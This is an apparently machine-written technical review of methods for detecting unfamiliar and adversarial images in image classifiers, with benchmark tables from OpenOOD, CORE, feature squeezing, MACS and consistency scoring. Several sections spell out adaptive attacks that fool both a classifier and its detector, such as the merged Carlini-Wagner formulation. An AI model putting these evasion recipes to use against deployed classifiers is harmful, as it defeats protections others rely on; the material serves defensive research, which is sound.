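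Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to beat their own baseline. They attached a decoder to the digit classifier, trained it to reconstruct the input, and then trained a small module to tell normal training images from blurred, rotated or noisy ones. This raised the average AUROC on the five unfamiliar sets from 93% to 100%. One of those sets was Gaussian noise, which was also a training distortion, but the module also detected letters and photographs, which it had never trained on.

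### Outlier exposure

In 2019 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich took the next step, which was to train the classifier itself on sample outliers. Their method, outlier exposure, adds a second term to the usual loss. For a familiar image x with label y and an outlier x′, the loss is:

L = −log p_y(x) + λ · [ −(1/K) · (log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)) ]

The first term trains the classifier to label the familiar image correctly. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on the outlier, and λ sets its weight. With ten classes, the bracket equals 2.30 for an even split and 4.15 when one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. This training is meant to make the classifier similarly unsure about outliers it hasn't trained on, so that MSP or another confidence score will detect them.

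How well outlier exposure works depends on the outliers it is tested on. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested it with training outliers whose classes did not overlap with those of the test outliers. For the CIFAR datasets, the training outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 88.3% on near-OOD images, compared with 80.3% for MSP on an ordinary classifier. On far-OOD images it reached 81.4%, above MSP's 77.8% but below several methods that used no outliers.

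Zhang and colleagues attribute the strong near-OOD result to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The pictures are much alike even though the classes differ. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, outlier training gave a far-OOD AUROC of 89.0%, slightly below the 90.1% that plain MSP got without it. A defender who can collect outliers like those the system will receive should probably train on them, but the classifier doesn't learn to recognize unfamiliar images in general.

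It is easy to build this assumption into a test without noticing, as happened in the benchmark's first version. Its training outliers shared classes with its test outliers, and Zhang and colleagues admit that this turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

### How the scores compare

OpenOOD v1.5 compares the methods on four sets of known classes. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD images come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet-21K categories, and NINCO, a smaller, hand-checked set. The classifier is a ResNet-50 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18 for the other three sets. Each cell below gives the near-OOD AUROC and then the far-OOD AUROC, in percent.

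| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
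| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 | not tested |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best throughout. ASH, which sets most of an image's smaller late-layer activations to zero before computing the logits, was the best of these scores on the full ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. KNN was strong on CIFAR-10 but fell behind MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet. Energy outperforms MSP mainly on far-OOD images, so its advantage is less decisive than the worked example suggests. On near-OOD images, the two are within a point of each other in every column.

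These figures are still the common standard of comparison, and *RankOOD* (2026) uses them to evaluate a new training method. The method teaches the network to rank all its classes in a fixed order for each predicted class, and treats a broken order as a sign of an unfamiliar image. When an image was classified as an airplane and the first eight classes were in the expected order, the ninth was also as expected 92% of the time for CIFAR-10 images and 55% of the time for CIFAR-100 images.

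On near-OOD images, whose unknown classes resemble the known ones, *RankOOD* reports an average AUROC of 85.4% for its own method and 83.9% for MSP across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200 ImageNet classes. A decade of work has therefore raised this average by 1.5 points for methods that train without outliers. The gain in FPR95 was larger, with a fall from 52.6% to 44.8%. Far-OOD detection improved more. The best average AUROC was 91.2%, for a trained variant of ODIN called G-ODIN, against 86.2% for MSP. However, G-ODIN averaged only 81.2% on near-OOD images, which is worse than MSP.

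Training the classifier differently can improve detection even when the confidence score stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested AugMix, a training method that mixes altered copies of each image. On the full ImageNet, it raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%, but MSP's only from 76.0% to 77.5%. They also got better results with DINOv2, a large network that learned its features from unlabeled images, than with a conventionally trained network of the same design.

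### CORE

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, try to explain why scores that work well in one setting fail in another. Logit scores measure how confident the classifier is, and a strange image can produce a confident answer. Feature scores measure whether an image resembles the training data, but they mix that information with confidence. CORE separates the two by splitting the features f into a part that points along the predicted class's weight vector w and a remainder:

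f_par = ((f · w) / ‖w‖²) · w

f_rest = f − f_par

Take features of (3, 4) and (3, −4) and a weight vector of (1, 0). Both images get a logit of 3 for that class, so the classifier's support for its answer is the same, but the remainders (0, 4) and (0, −4) point in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues found that the remainders of familiar images in one class tend to point the same way, while those of OOD images often don't. They therefore compute each class's average direction m_c from training images and score a new image by the cosine between its remainder and the average for the predicted class:

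S_rest = (f_rest · m_ŷ) / ‖f_rest‖

The final score is the sum of this cosine and the energy, each put on a common scale by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation.

CORE was compared with 16 other scores on five networks: two trained on CIFAR-100 and three trained on ImageNet, two of them transformers. Each network was tested on eight sets of OOD images. CORE had the highest average AUROC, 84.9%, followed by 83.6% for MDS++, which is the Mahalanobis score on features rescaled to unit length. Energy averaged 80.6% and MSP 79.2%. The remainder alone averaged 81.3%, so the two parts of CORE were about equally useful and worked better together. On ImageNet, CORE needed only about 13 training images per class to set up, and using all the training images improved the AUROC by at most 0.8 points.

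Yang and colleagues' explanation is weaker than their results. They argue that the two signals fail nearly independently because the two feature components are perpendicular. But perpendicular components can still vary together from image to image, and energy also depends on the logits of the other classes, which the remainder helps determine. Independence therefore has to be measured, and the correlation they found on familiar images was below 0.1 for three of the five networks, 0.32 for a fourth and 0.49 for the fifth, a wide residual network on which CORE gained no lead. They also describe the sum as flagging an image if either signal is abnormal, but a very high confidence can cancel out an unusual remainder.

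With the ResNet-50, CORE tied for first with SCALE, a score that prunes and rescales activations. Both averaged 86.7% across eight OOD sets, but the tie depends on including ImageNet-O. Zhang and colleagues reject this set because its makers selected images to fool a ResNet-50 that used MSP. That selection puts confidence-based scores at a disadvantage. Without ImageNet-O, SCALE averages 87.3% and CORE averages 85.8%. On Swin-B, one of the transformers, CORE leads with or without ImageNet-O.

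### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

CORE was weakest on unknown classes close to the known ones. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 77.4%, slightly below the 78.7% of plain MSP. Yang and colleagues say the remainders of such images point in much the same directions as those of familiar images, and they expect any method that compares an image with its predicted class to have this problem. The older Mahalanobis score did worst, with an AUROC of 46.2% on SSB-hard using the ResNet-50, slightly below chance.

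Zhang and colleagues labeled the CIFAR test sets "near" or "far" by what the images show. They found this too ambiguous for ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped those test sets by how hard they were for detectors. The large gap between near and far on ImageNet therefore results partly from how the groups were defined. On CIFAR-100, where the grouping is independent of the results, MSP did slightly better on near images than on far ones. In Yang and colleagues' test of the ResNet-18, MSP got only 68.0% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like any CIFAR-100 class.

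A detector can also wrongly flag images of known classes because they look unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, stylized and newly collected images of the known ImageNet classes to the in-distribution group. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, and that of MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A defender who rejects every image these scores flag would therefore lose many that the classifier might have labelled correctly.

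### Rankings that change with the network

The table below averages the per-dataset results in CORE over the near-OOD and far-OOD sets, again without ImageNet-O, to show which score would have been the best choice for each network. ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are the transformers. NNGuide multiplies energy by a measure of similarity to training images, ComboOOD adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance, and ReAct caps unusually large activations.

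| Network and familiar data | MSP, near | Best score, near | MSP, far | Best score, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.3 | NNGuide, 80.2 | 77.9 | ComboOOD, 90.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.7 | Largest logit, 78.5 | 73.6 | ComboOOD, 89.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.3 | SCALE, 77.8 | 82.0 | ReAct, 92.0 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 74.3 | MDS++, 77.8 | 82.3 | CORE, 86.8 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 81.1 | CORE, 87.0 | 87.4 | CORE, 91.9 |

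On near-OOD images, a different score did best on each of the five networks. The best of the 17 scores on each network beat MSP by one to six points, but a user could expect less, since these winners were picked after seeing the results. The gains on far-OOD images are larger. ComboOOD's lead on CIFAR-100 comes partly from a resized version of the LSUN scene collection, on which it scored 99% or more. Zhang and colleagues exclude that set because resizing left artifacts that make detection trivial, but ComboOOD still leads without it.

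A confidence score can work well on one network and fail on another. ASH had an average AUROC of 83.7% on the ResNet-50 but only 36.8%, worse than guessing, on ViT-B/16. According to Yang and colleagues, removing small activations, as ASH does, causes little harm in a network like the ResNet-50, where most features are near zero for any given image, but destroys information in a transformer, which spreads its signal more evenly. Zhang and colleagues had already found in 2023 that ASH and ReAct were much less effective on transformers, while relative Mahalanobis did better there.

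KNN also scored poorly on ViT-B/16, with an AUROC of 44.8%, mainly because it had too few comparison images. Yang and colleagues had given every method about 1% of the ImageNet training data, and with all of it KNN reached 77.8%. On Swin-B, however, KNN's AUROC fell from 83.6% with 1% of the data to 71.4% with 10%, then rose to 85.9% with all of it. Testing KNN at only one of these sizes could easily give a misleading picture of how well it works.

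### Settings chosen on the test outliers

Many scores have settings, such as ODIN's temperature and step size, and the best values depend on the outliers. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the original tests of ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, among others, the settings were chosen on the same outliers used for the final result. This makes a detector look better than it would be on unseen outliers. In OpenOOD v1.5, where ODIN could not be tuned this way, it scored below MSP on near-OOD images in every column. ODIN's earlier advantage may have come partly from the tuning, although the networks and test sets also differed.

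OpenOOD v1.5 tunes on separate outliers whose classes don't appear in the test. For the CIFAR datasets, these outliers come from 20 classes held out from Tiny ImageNet, and the remaining classes form one of the near-OOD test sets. This is much stricter than the older practice, but the tuning images still come from the same collection as some of the test images. A defender can't count on having tuning images from the same source as the outliers they will face. The problem grows when a score is used in a new field. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) repeats the search for settings on each benchmark, because most methods' usual settings were chosen for CIFAR and ImageNet. The search uses sample outliers if the benchmark supplies them for tuning.

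Even a score with no settings needs a threshold, and Zhang and colleagues compute FPR95 using a threshold set on the test outliers. A defender who doesn't have those outliers has to set the threshold on familiar images and can't know how many outliers will be missed. FPR95 can also rank scores differently than AUROC does. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, energy has a slightly higher AUROC than MSP (91.2% against 90.7%), but when each catches 95% of the outliers, energy flags 41.7% of familiar images and MSP flags 31.7%.

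Researchers can also make mistakes when dividing up the classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes near-OOD tests that label a class as unknown even though the network trained on it. If images of that class stay in the data used to fit the detector, the detector learns to treat them as familiar, and the resulting score may reflect this contamination more than the method.

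## Confidence scores tested on adversarial images

Low confidence was often a useful warning in those tests because nobody had altered the unfamiliar images to raise their confidence scores. But many adversarial attacks raise confidence, even if the attacker doesn't know there is a detector.

### How an attack raises confidence

PGD increases the classifier's loss for the true class, and nothing in its formula makes it stop when the label changes. Suppose only two classes matter, and let d be the wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit. Then:

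loss = log(1 + exp(d))

probability of the wrong class = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If d is the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's, the label flips at d = 0, where the loss is 0.69 and each class has a probability of 50%. At d = 2 the loss is 2.13 and the wrong class has a probability of 88%. At d = 10 the loss is 10.0 and that probability is 99.995%. The loss keeps growing by about one for every further unit of d, so PGD's remaining steps raise the model's confidence in the wrong class. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where the top two classes are nearly tied.

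Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, measured the average probability of the predicted class under several attacks:

| Images | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.2 | 75.5 |
| Basic iterative method | 95.3 | 99.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 97–98 | 76 |
| Gradient sign | 84.9 | 64.0 |
| DeepFool | 73.5 | 79.6 |

The basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, made both classifiers more confident than they were on clean images. DeepFool produced low-confidence predictions on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where the classifier was unsure of many clean images anyway. The Carlini-Wagner attack lets the attacker choose the confidence level, and Xu and colleagues aimed for high confidence because a defender could otherwise reject the images easily. Success against low-confidence attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector works, since an attacker can usually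 change a setting to raise the confidence.

### Kalita and Singh's comparison

Kalita and Singh's tests on 14 CIFAR-10 networks show how large this effect can be. They attacked each network with PGD three times, using 500 images each time. The 42 runs differ in their images and random noise, but they include only 14 trained networks.

The six mild changes behind their consistency score are a rotation of two degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of the six copies that keep the original label. Confidence deviation is the average change in the top probability. The score combines them:

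consistency = ½ · stability + ½ · (1 − deviation)

If four of the six copies keep the label and the top probability changes by 0.10 on average, the score is ½ · 0.667 + ½ · 0.90 = 0.78. A low score counts as suspicious. Feature drift, how far the network's last-layer features move under the same six changes, was also tested.

| Images to detect (AUROC) | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Consistency | Consistency, noise only | Feature drift |
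|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.723 | 0.829 | 0.583 | 0.914 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.224 | 0.936 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.875 | 0.726 | 0.061 | 0.888 |
| House numbers | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.841 | 0.910 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.801 | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.811 |

The energy score fails in the same way as MSP because PGD raises the largest logit. The Mahalanobis score doesn't depend on confidence, and it probably improves as the attack budget grows because stronger attacks push the features further from any class average. The consistency score gets worse as the budget grows, possibly because the wrong class's lead becomes too large for a mild change to overturn.

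Before running these tests, Kalita and Singh predicted in writing that consistency would beat MSP and the margin under attack, and it did in all 42 runs at every budget. They also correctly predicted that it would not beat energy or Mahalanobis on the house numbers, or MSP on CIFAR-100. Because they made these predictions in advance, the result is more convincing than one found by trying many scores and reporting the winner. However, they did not predict that the noise-only version would beat MSP on the house numbers, or that feature drift would beat the other scores under attack.

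Averaging the probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image detected the classifier's own mistakes on clean images better than MSP did, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.920. This contradicted another prediction, that no score of this type would beat MSP at this task. Averaging uses the copies to improve the confidence estimate, while the consistency score, which reached only 0.904, measures how much the predictions for the copies differ.

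### When consistency adds information

Kalita and Singh explain the difference between clean and attacked images with a short inequality. Let γ be the logit margin, and let Δ be the list of changes that a blur, say, makes to all the logits. The label can flip only if the top logit falls and another one rises by a combined amount of at least γ, so every flip satisfies:

γ ≤ |Δ_top| + max |Δ_other| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

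For logits of 6, 2 and 1, the margin between the top two is 4. If the blur lowers the first logit by 1.5 and raises the second by 1.5, they become 4.5 and 3.5, and the label stays the same. If each changes by 2 instead, both become 4 and the classes tie. The length ‖Δ‖ is then √8, so √2 · ‖Δ‖ equals the margin of 4.

A flip therefore depends on the margin and on how far the logits move. The clean output already contains the margin, so consistency can add something only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same output. On clean images, they move only slightly further. In 84 runs with other networks, Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten bands by margin and used how far the logits moved to predict errors within each band. The average AUROC was 0.515, close to guessing. The consistency score mostly repeats the margin, and calculating it made classification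 8 to 15 times slower.

An attack breaks this pattern because it creates a large margin artificially. The large margin of a clean truck photograph may come from shapes that survive a slight blur, while the margin of an attacked photograph comes from a fine perturbation that the blur partly removes. Blurring can therefore affect the two photographs differently even when their logits are the same. This would also explain why the noise-only score did so badly under PGD, since adding faint noise doesn't smooth the perturbation away.

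Ordinary noise has a similar effect. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the networks' average confidence was 38 percentage points above their accuracy, and consistency beat the margin at finding errors by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blur alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. But when Kalita and Singh trained a combination of consistency and confidence on other kinds of distortion, adding consistency improved the AUROC on noise by only 0.002, so a defender would need to know what kind of distortion to expect.

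### A certificate against accidental flips

Kalita and Singh use the same inequality to derive a guarantee that needs only the margin of a new image. The defender takes n unlabeled ordinary images, applies the six changes to each, and records each image's largest value of √2 · ‖Δ‖. The defender then sorts these values from smallest to largest and sets the threshold q to the value at position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up, where β is the allowed error rate. With 1,000 images and β = 5%, q is the 951st value. A new image receives a certificate if its margin is above q.

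If one of the six changes flips a certified image, the inequality implies that the image's value of √2 · ‖Δ‖ is also above q. When the new image comes from the same source as the others, its value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it is above q is at most β. Thus β limits the share of all images that are both certified and flipped, not the share of certified images that flip.

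At β = 5%, the method certified 23.2% of images on average. In the worst of the 84 runs, only 0.3% of images were certified and then flipped. The networks classified 98.9% of certified images correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The certified share ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another set of small photographs.

The certificate is useful against small accidental changes, but not against an attacker. An adversarial image doesn't come from the same source as the calibration images, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. PGD also increases the wrong class's margin, which is what the certificate checks, so a confidently misclassified image could easily receive a certificate.

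### An attack on the consistency score

Kalita and Singh then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. On four of the 14 networks they ran 20 steps of PGD to maximize:

CE(x′, y) − λ · average over k of [ CE(Tₖx′, ŷ) + |c(Tₖx′) − c(x′)| ]

CE(x′, y) is the classifier's loss for the true class y, Tₖx′ is the image after the k-th mild change, ŷ is the current prediction for x′, and c is the top probability. The first term pushes the image towards a wrong class. The second rewards predictions that stay the same under the six changes, and λ sets its weight. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so when computing gradients the attack treats it as if it left the image unchanged.

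| Budget | Weight λ | Attacks that changed the answer | AUROC of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

A detector could catch every successful attack and still have an AUROC of 0.09. Suppose that 94 of 100 altered images are still classified correctly and look more stable than 97% of clean images, while the other 6 are misclassified and look less stable than every clean image. The AUROC is then 0.94 × 0.03 + 0.06 × 1, or about 0.09. It is low almost entirely because of the 94 failed attacks, which are harmless. The real detector wasn't that good, but successful attacks did tend to look less stable than failed ones, and consistency separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.86.

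The results at weight 1 are worse for the defender. If a score has an AUROC of 0.67 and its threshold flags 5% of clean images, it can flag at most 0.67 / 0.95, or about 71%, of attacked images. At a budget of 8/255, 86% of attacks changed the answer. Even if every image that kept its label evaded the detector, roughly one attack in seven must have fooled both the classifier and the detector. The true share could be much higher. At 4/255, where 70% of attacks changed the answer, the same calculation gives no useful minimum.

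Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker using this formula can fool the classifier or keep the prediction stable, but rarely both. Much of that trade-off may come from the formula itself. Before the label flips, ŷ is still the true class y, and the mildly changed copies look much like x′. Ignoring the small term for confidence changes, the formula is then roughly (1 − λ) · CE(x′, y). At λ = 5 this becomes −4 · CE(x′, y), so maximizing it makes the classifier more confident in the correct label, and the label seldom flips.

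A better attacker could choose a wrong class in advance and get the classifier to assign it to the image and all six copies, or change the predicted label first and add the stability term later. Kalita and Singh say they did not test stronger formulas, and they do not claim that the detector is robust. Their attack ran for only twenty steps with one poorly suited formula, so it can't show that images able to fool both the classifier and the detector are rare.

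### Feature squeezing

Checking whether a prediction stays the same after a harmless change is an older idea. Xu and colleagues called their version feature squeezing because it removes detail that an attacker could use. They reduced the number of brightness levels, replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or averaged similar patches from different parts of the image. Reducing a digit image to one bit per pixel turns every pixel black or white, so a change of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.20.

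The detector compares the classifier's probabilities for every class before and after each squeeze. For each squeeze, it adds up the absolute differences, and its score is the largest of these totals. If a picture gets probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and a squeezed copy gets 0.2 and 0.8, the total for that squeeze is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. Xu and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 5% of clean images, so setting it requires no adversarial images.

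Against fixed attacks, Xu and colleagues' detector caught 98% of successful adversarial images on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with actual false positive rates of 4%, 5% and 8%. They counted failed attacks separately, and the detector flagged only 20–25% of those. Combining the two groups would have understated its detection rate for successful attacks.

The detector did much worse on some attacks than on average. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of gradient sign images and 55% of basic iterative method images. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes, which squeezing can't undo. That doesn't explain the iterative method result very well. Its changes on CIFAR-10 were smaller in both the L2 and L∞ norms than those of the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack, yet the detector caught at least 98% of the images from that attack. On both colour datasets, the three hardest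 attacks to detect were untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counted as a success. Perhaps the images from these attacks tend to be assigned to a class similar to the true one, and their squeezed copies are more likely to stay in that class.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the squeezing against attackers who knew about it. For every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried, they found an adversarial version that still fooled the classifier after median smoothing, and the changes were no larger on average than without the defence. Reducing the number of brightness levels worked better. With eight levels per colour on CIFAR-10, the average L2 change rose from 0.214 to 0.945, but He and colleagues still considered it imperceptible. They then made adversarial images whose probabilities stayed similar before and after squeezing, and concluded that the combined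 detector was little stronger than reducing brightness levels alone.

Xu et al. disputed how damaging this was. He et al. had reported a 100% success rate against an earlier version of the combined detector, which had a threshold above 0.3. Against the final MNIST detector, whose threshold was 0.0029, the same attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted as a success. The changes were often conspicuous, and the most altered pixel in each image changed by 0.79 on average. When Xu et al. limited changes to 0.3 per pixel, the success rate fell to 1%.

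That last result is weaker than it looks. They describe clipping the attack's changes to the limit, and if they clipped the images only after the attack finished, it never searched for the best image within that limit. They also tested only MNIST, where a one-bit squeeze removes most small changes without damaging the digits, which isn't true of photographs. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that existing attacks with stronger settings could get past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

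Xu and colleagues also tried choosing the black-and-white cutoff at random, which reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. The rate rose to 46.5% when the attacker prepared for three possible cutoffs at once. Attacks on the random cutoff also required larger changes to the images.

### MACS

A detector can also examine how the network reached its answer instead of relying on the final confidence. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) presents Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring (MACS), which compares the evidence for each class at many layers with the usual pattern for the predicted class.

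At each chosen layer, MACS compresses the incoming activations into a short list of numbers, keeping the directions that most affect the layer's output. It then calculates how strongly the image belongs to each of several clusters found in the training data. Suppose an image belongs 70% to a cluster that is 80% cats and 20% dogs, and 30% to one that is 10% cats and 90% dogs. The layer's estimate for cat is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, which leaves 0.41 for dog.

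Putting these estimates side by side gives a map G, with one row for each class and one column for each layer. For every class, MACS also makes a typical map P from training images that the network classified correctly and confidently. The score is the cosine similarity between the two:

score = (sum of P × G over all entries) / (‖P‖ · ‖G‖)

MACS gives an image classified as a truck a low confidence score if the network's earlier layers don't show the usual pattern for trucks. It needs no adversarial or unfamiliar images for training.

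Capelli and colleagues tested it on VGG16, a convolutional network, and on the transformer ViT-B/16, both trained on CIFAR-100. They counted only attacks that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Each cell gives the AUROC for VGG16 and then for ViT-B/16. The multi-layer version of Mahalanobis used examples of the other three attacks to learn how to combine its layers.

| Score | Basic iterative | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
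|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
| MACS | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.95 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.87 / 0.97 |

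MSP did very well against DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack because, with the settings used here, both stopped at low confidence. It was near chance against the other two attacks, which is still much better than the 0.023 that Kalita and Singh found at the same budget of 8/255. The networks were different, but the attacks here may also have been weaker. The basic iterative method changed only 68% of correct answers on ViT-B/16, while Kalita and Singh's 20-step attack changed 100% on their networks. The one-layer Mahalanobis score was also near chance on VGG16, so its good results in their study don't carry over to every network.

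MACS performed more evenly across the four attacks, but it missed many adversarial images at a usable threshold. When it accepted 95% of correctly classified clean images, it also accepted 73% of successful PGD images on VGG16 and 53% on ViT-B/16. Feature squeezing accepted 32% and 48%. The main advantage of MACS was speed. On VGG16 it added about three times the network's normal running time, and on ViT-B/16 an amount about equal to the normal running time. Feature squeezing added 290 and 180 times the normal running time. For detecting ordinary mistakes on clean images, MSP had a higher AUROC than MACS on both networks.

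Capelli and colleagues argue that methods using internal activations are by design more robust to attacks. Their experiments can't establish this, because all four attacks targeted only the classifier and none was adapted to MACS. The compression, cluster memberships and cosine similarity all have gradients, so an attacker with access to the network and the stored maps could pick a wrong class and change the image until the network predicts that class and the image's map resembles the class's typical map.

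## Ten detectors retested by an attacker who knows them

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors for adversarial images, taken from the first seven papers to propose them, and designed each attack around the detector it targeted. All ten detectors failed. Some of the original papers had already tested their detectors against adaptive attacks, and the detectors seemed to survive, so a poorly designed attack can easily make a detector look robust.

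The tests used MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. Each detector first faced a fixed attack, usually stronger than the one in its original paper. Most then faced a white-box attack, and several also faced an attacker who knew the design but not the parameters. The attacker always had to make the classifier output a specific wrong class chosen in advance, which is harder than causing just any error.

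### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner had introduced their attack a year earlier in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Given an image x and a target class t, it searches for an altered image x′ that minimizes:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The loss ℓ subtracts the target class's logit from the highest other logit, and κ (kappa) sets how large the target's lead must be before the loss stops falling. If the target's logit is 9 and the next highest is 6, the difference is −3. With κ = 0, the loss is already at its minimum of 0, so the attack only makes the change smaller from there. The image ends up just past the class boundary, with low confidence. With κ = 5, the loss is −3 and can still fall to −5. At a lead of 5, the target class is about 148 times as probable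 as the next most likely class.

The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If c is too large, the attack reaches the target class but changes the image more than necessary. The attack therefore uses binary search to choose c. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, it writes the value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which can be any number.

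The attack uses logits instead of probabilities because one value of c can work for a whole search only if the slope of the loss stays roughly constant. Suppose only two classes matter and the true class's logit is 15 higher than the target's. The target's probability is then about 0.0000003, and a small increase in its logit hardly changes that probability. When the two classes are tied, the same increase raises the probability about 800,000 times as much. With probabilities, a c large enough to start the search would therefore be far too large near the boundary. On MNIST with random target classes, the version of the loss with κ = 0 succeeded on every image when it used logits, but on only 44–74% when it used probabilities.

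### Merging the classifier and the detector

If the detector is a separate network, the attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merge them into one function G, which has the classifier's N classes and an extra class for "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = zᵢ(x) for i from 1 to N

G(x)_N+1 = (D(x) + 1) · max over j of zⱼ(x)

Here D(x) is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Suppose the classifier's logits are 5, 8 and 2. If D(x) is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 8 = 12, the highest value, so G labels the image "adversarial". If D(x) is −0.5, the extra class gets only 0.5 × 8 = 4, and the second class wins with 8. (This assumes that the largest logit is positive.)

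The attacker can now run the Carlini-Wagner attack on G as if it were an ordinary classifier. Suppose the second class is the target. When D(x) is 0.5, the extra class has the highest logit among the other classes, so the attack focuses on fooling the detector. Once D(x) has fallen to −0.5, the first class has the highest logit among the others, and it is already below the target's. The attack works on whichever obstacle is currently largest, while the adaptive attack by Metzen and colleagues gave fixed weights to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. Multiplying by the largest logit also keeps the extra class's logit on a similar scale to the others, so one value of c can still work.

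### An extra class or a separate network

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) added an eleventh class to an MNIST classifier and trained it to put adversarial images there. The classifier caught over 99.7% of images from the gradient sign attack and 84% of those from the saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes the few pixels that most favour the target class. It put only 0.5% of clean images in the extra class.

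Grosse and colleagues had computed these attacks directly on the network with the extra class, so the attacker already had its parameters. The attack algorithms were weak, though, and how well the detector worked also depended on which one it had trained on. After training on gradient sign images alone, it caught less than 10% of the saliency map images.

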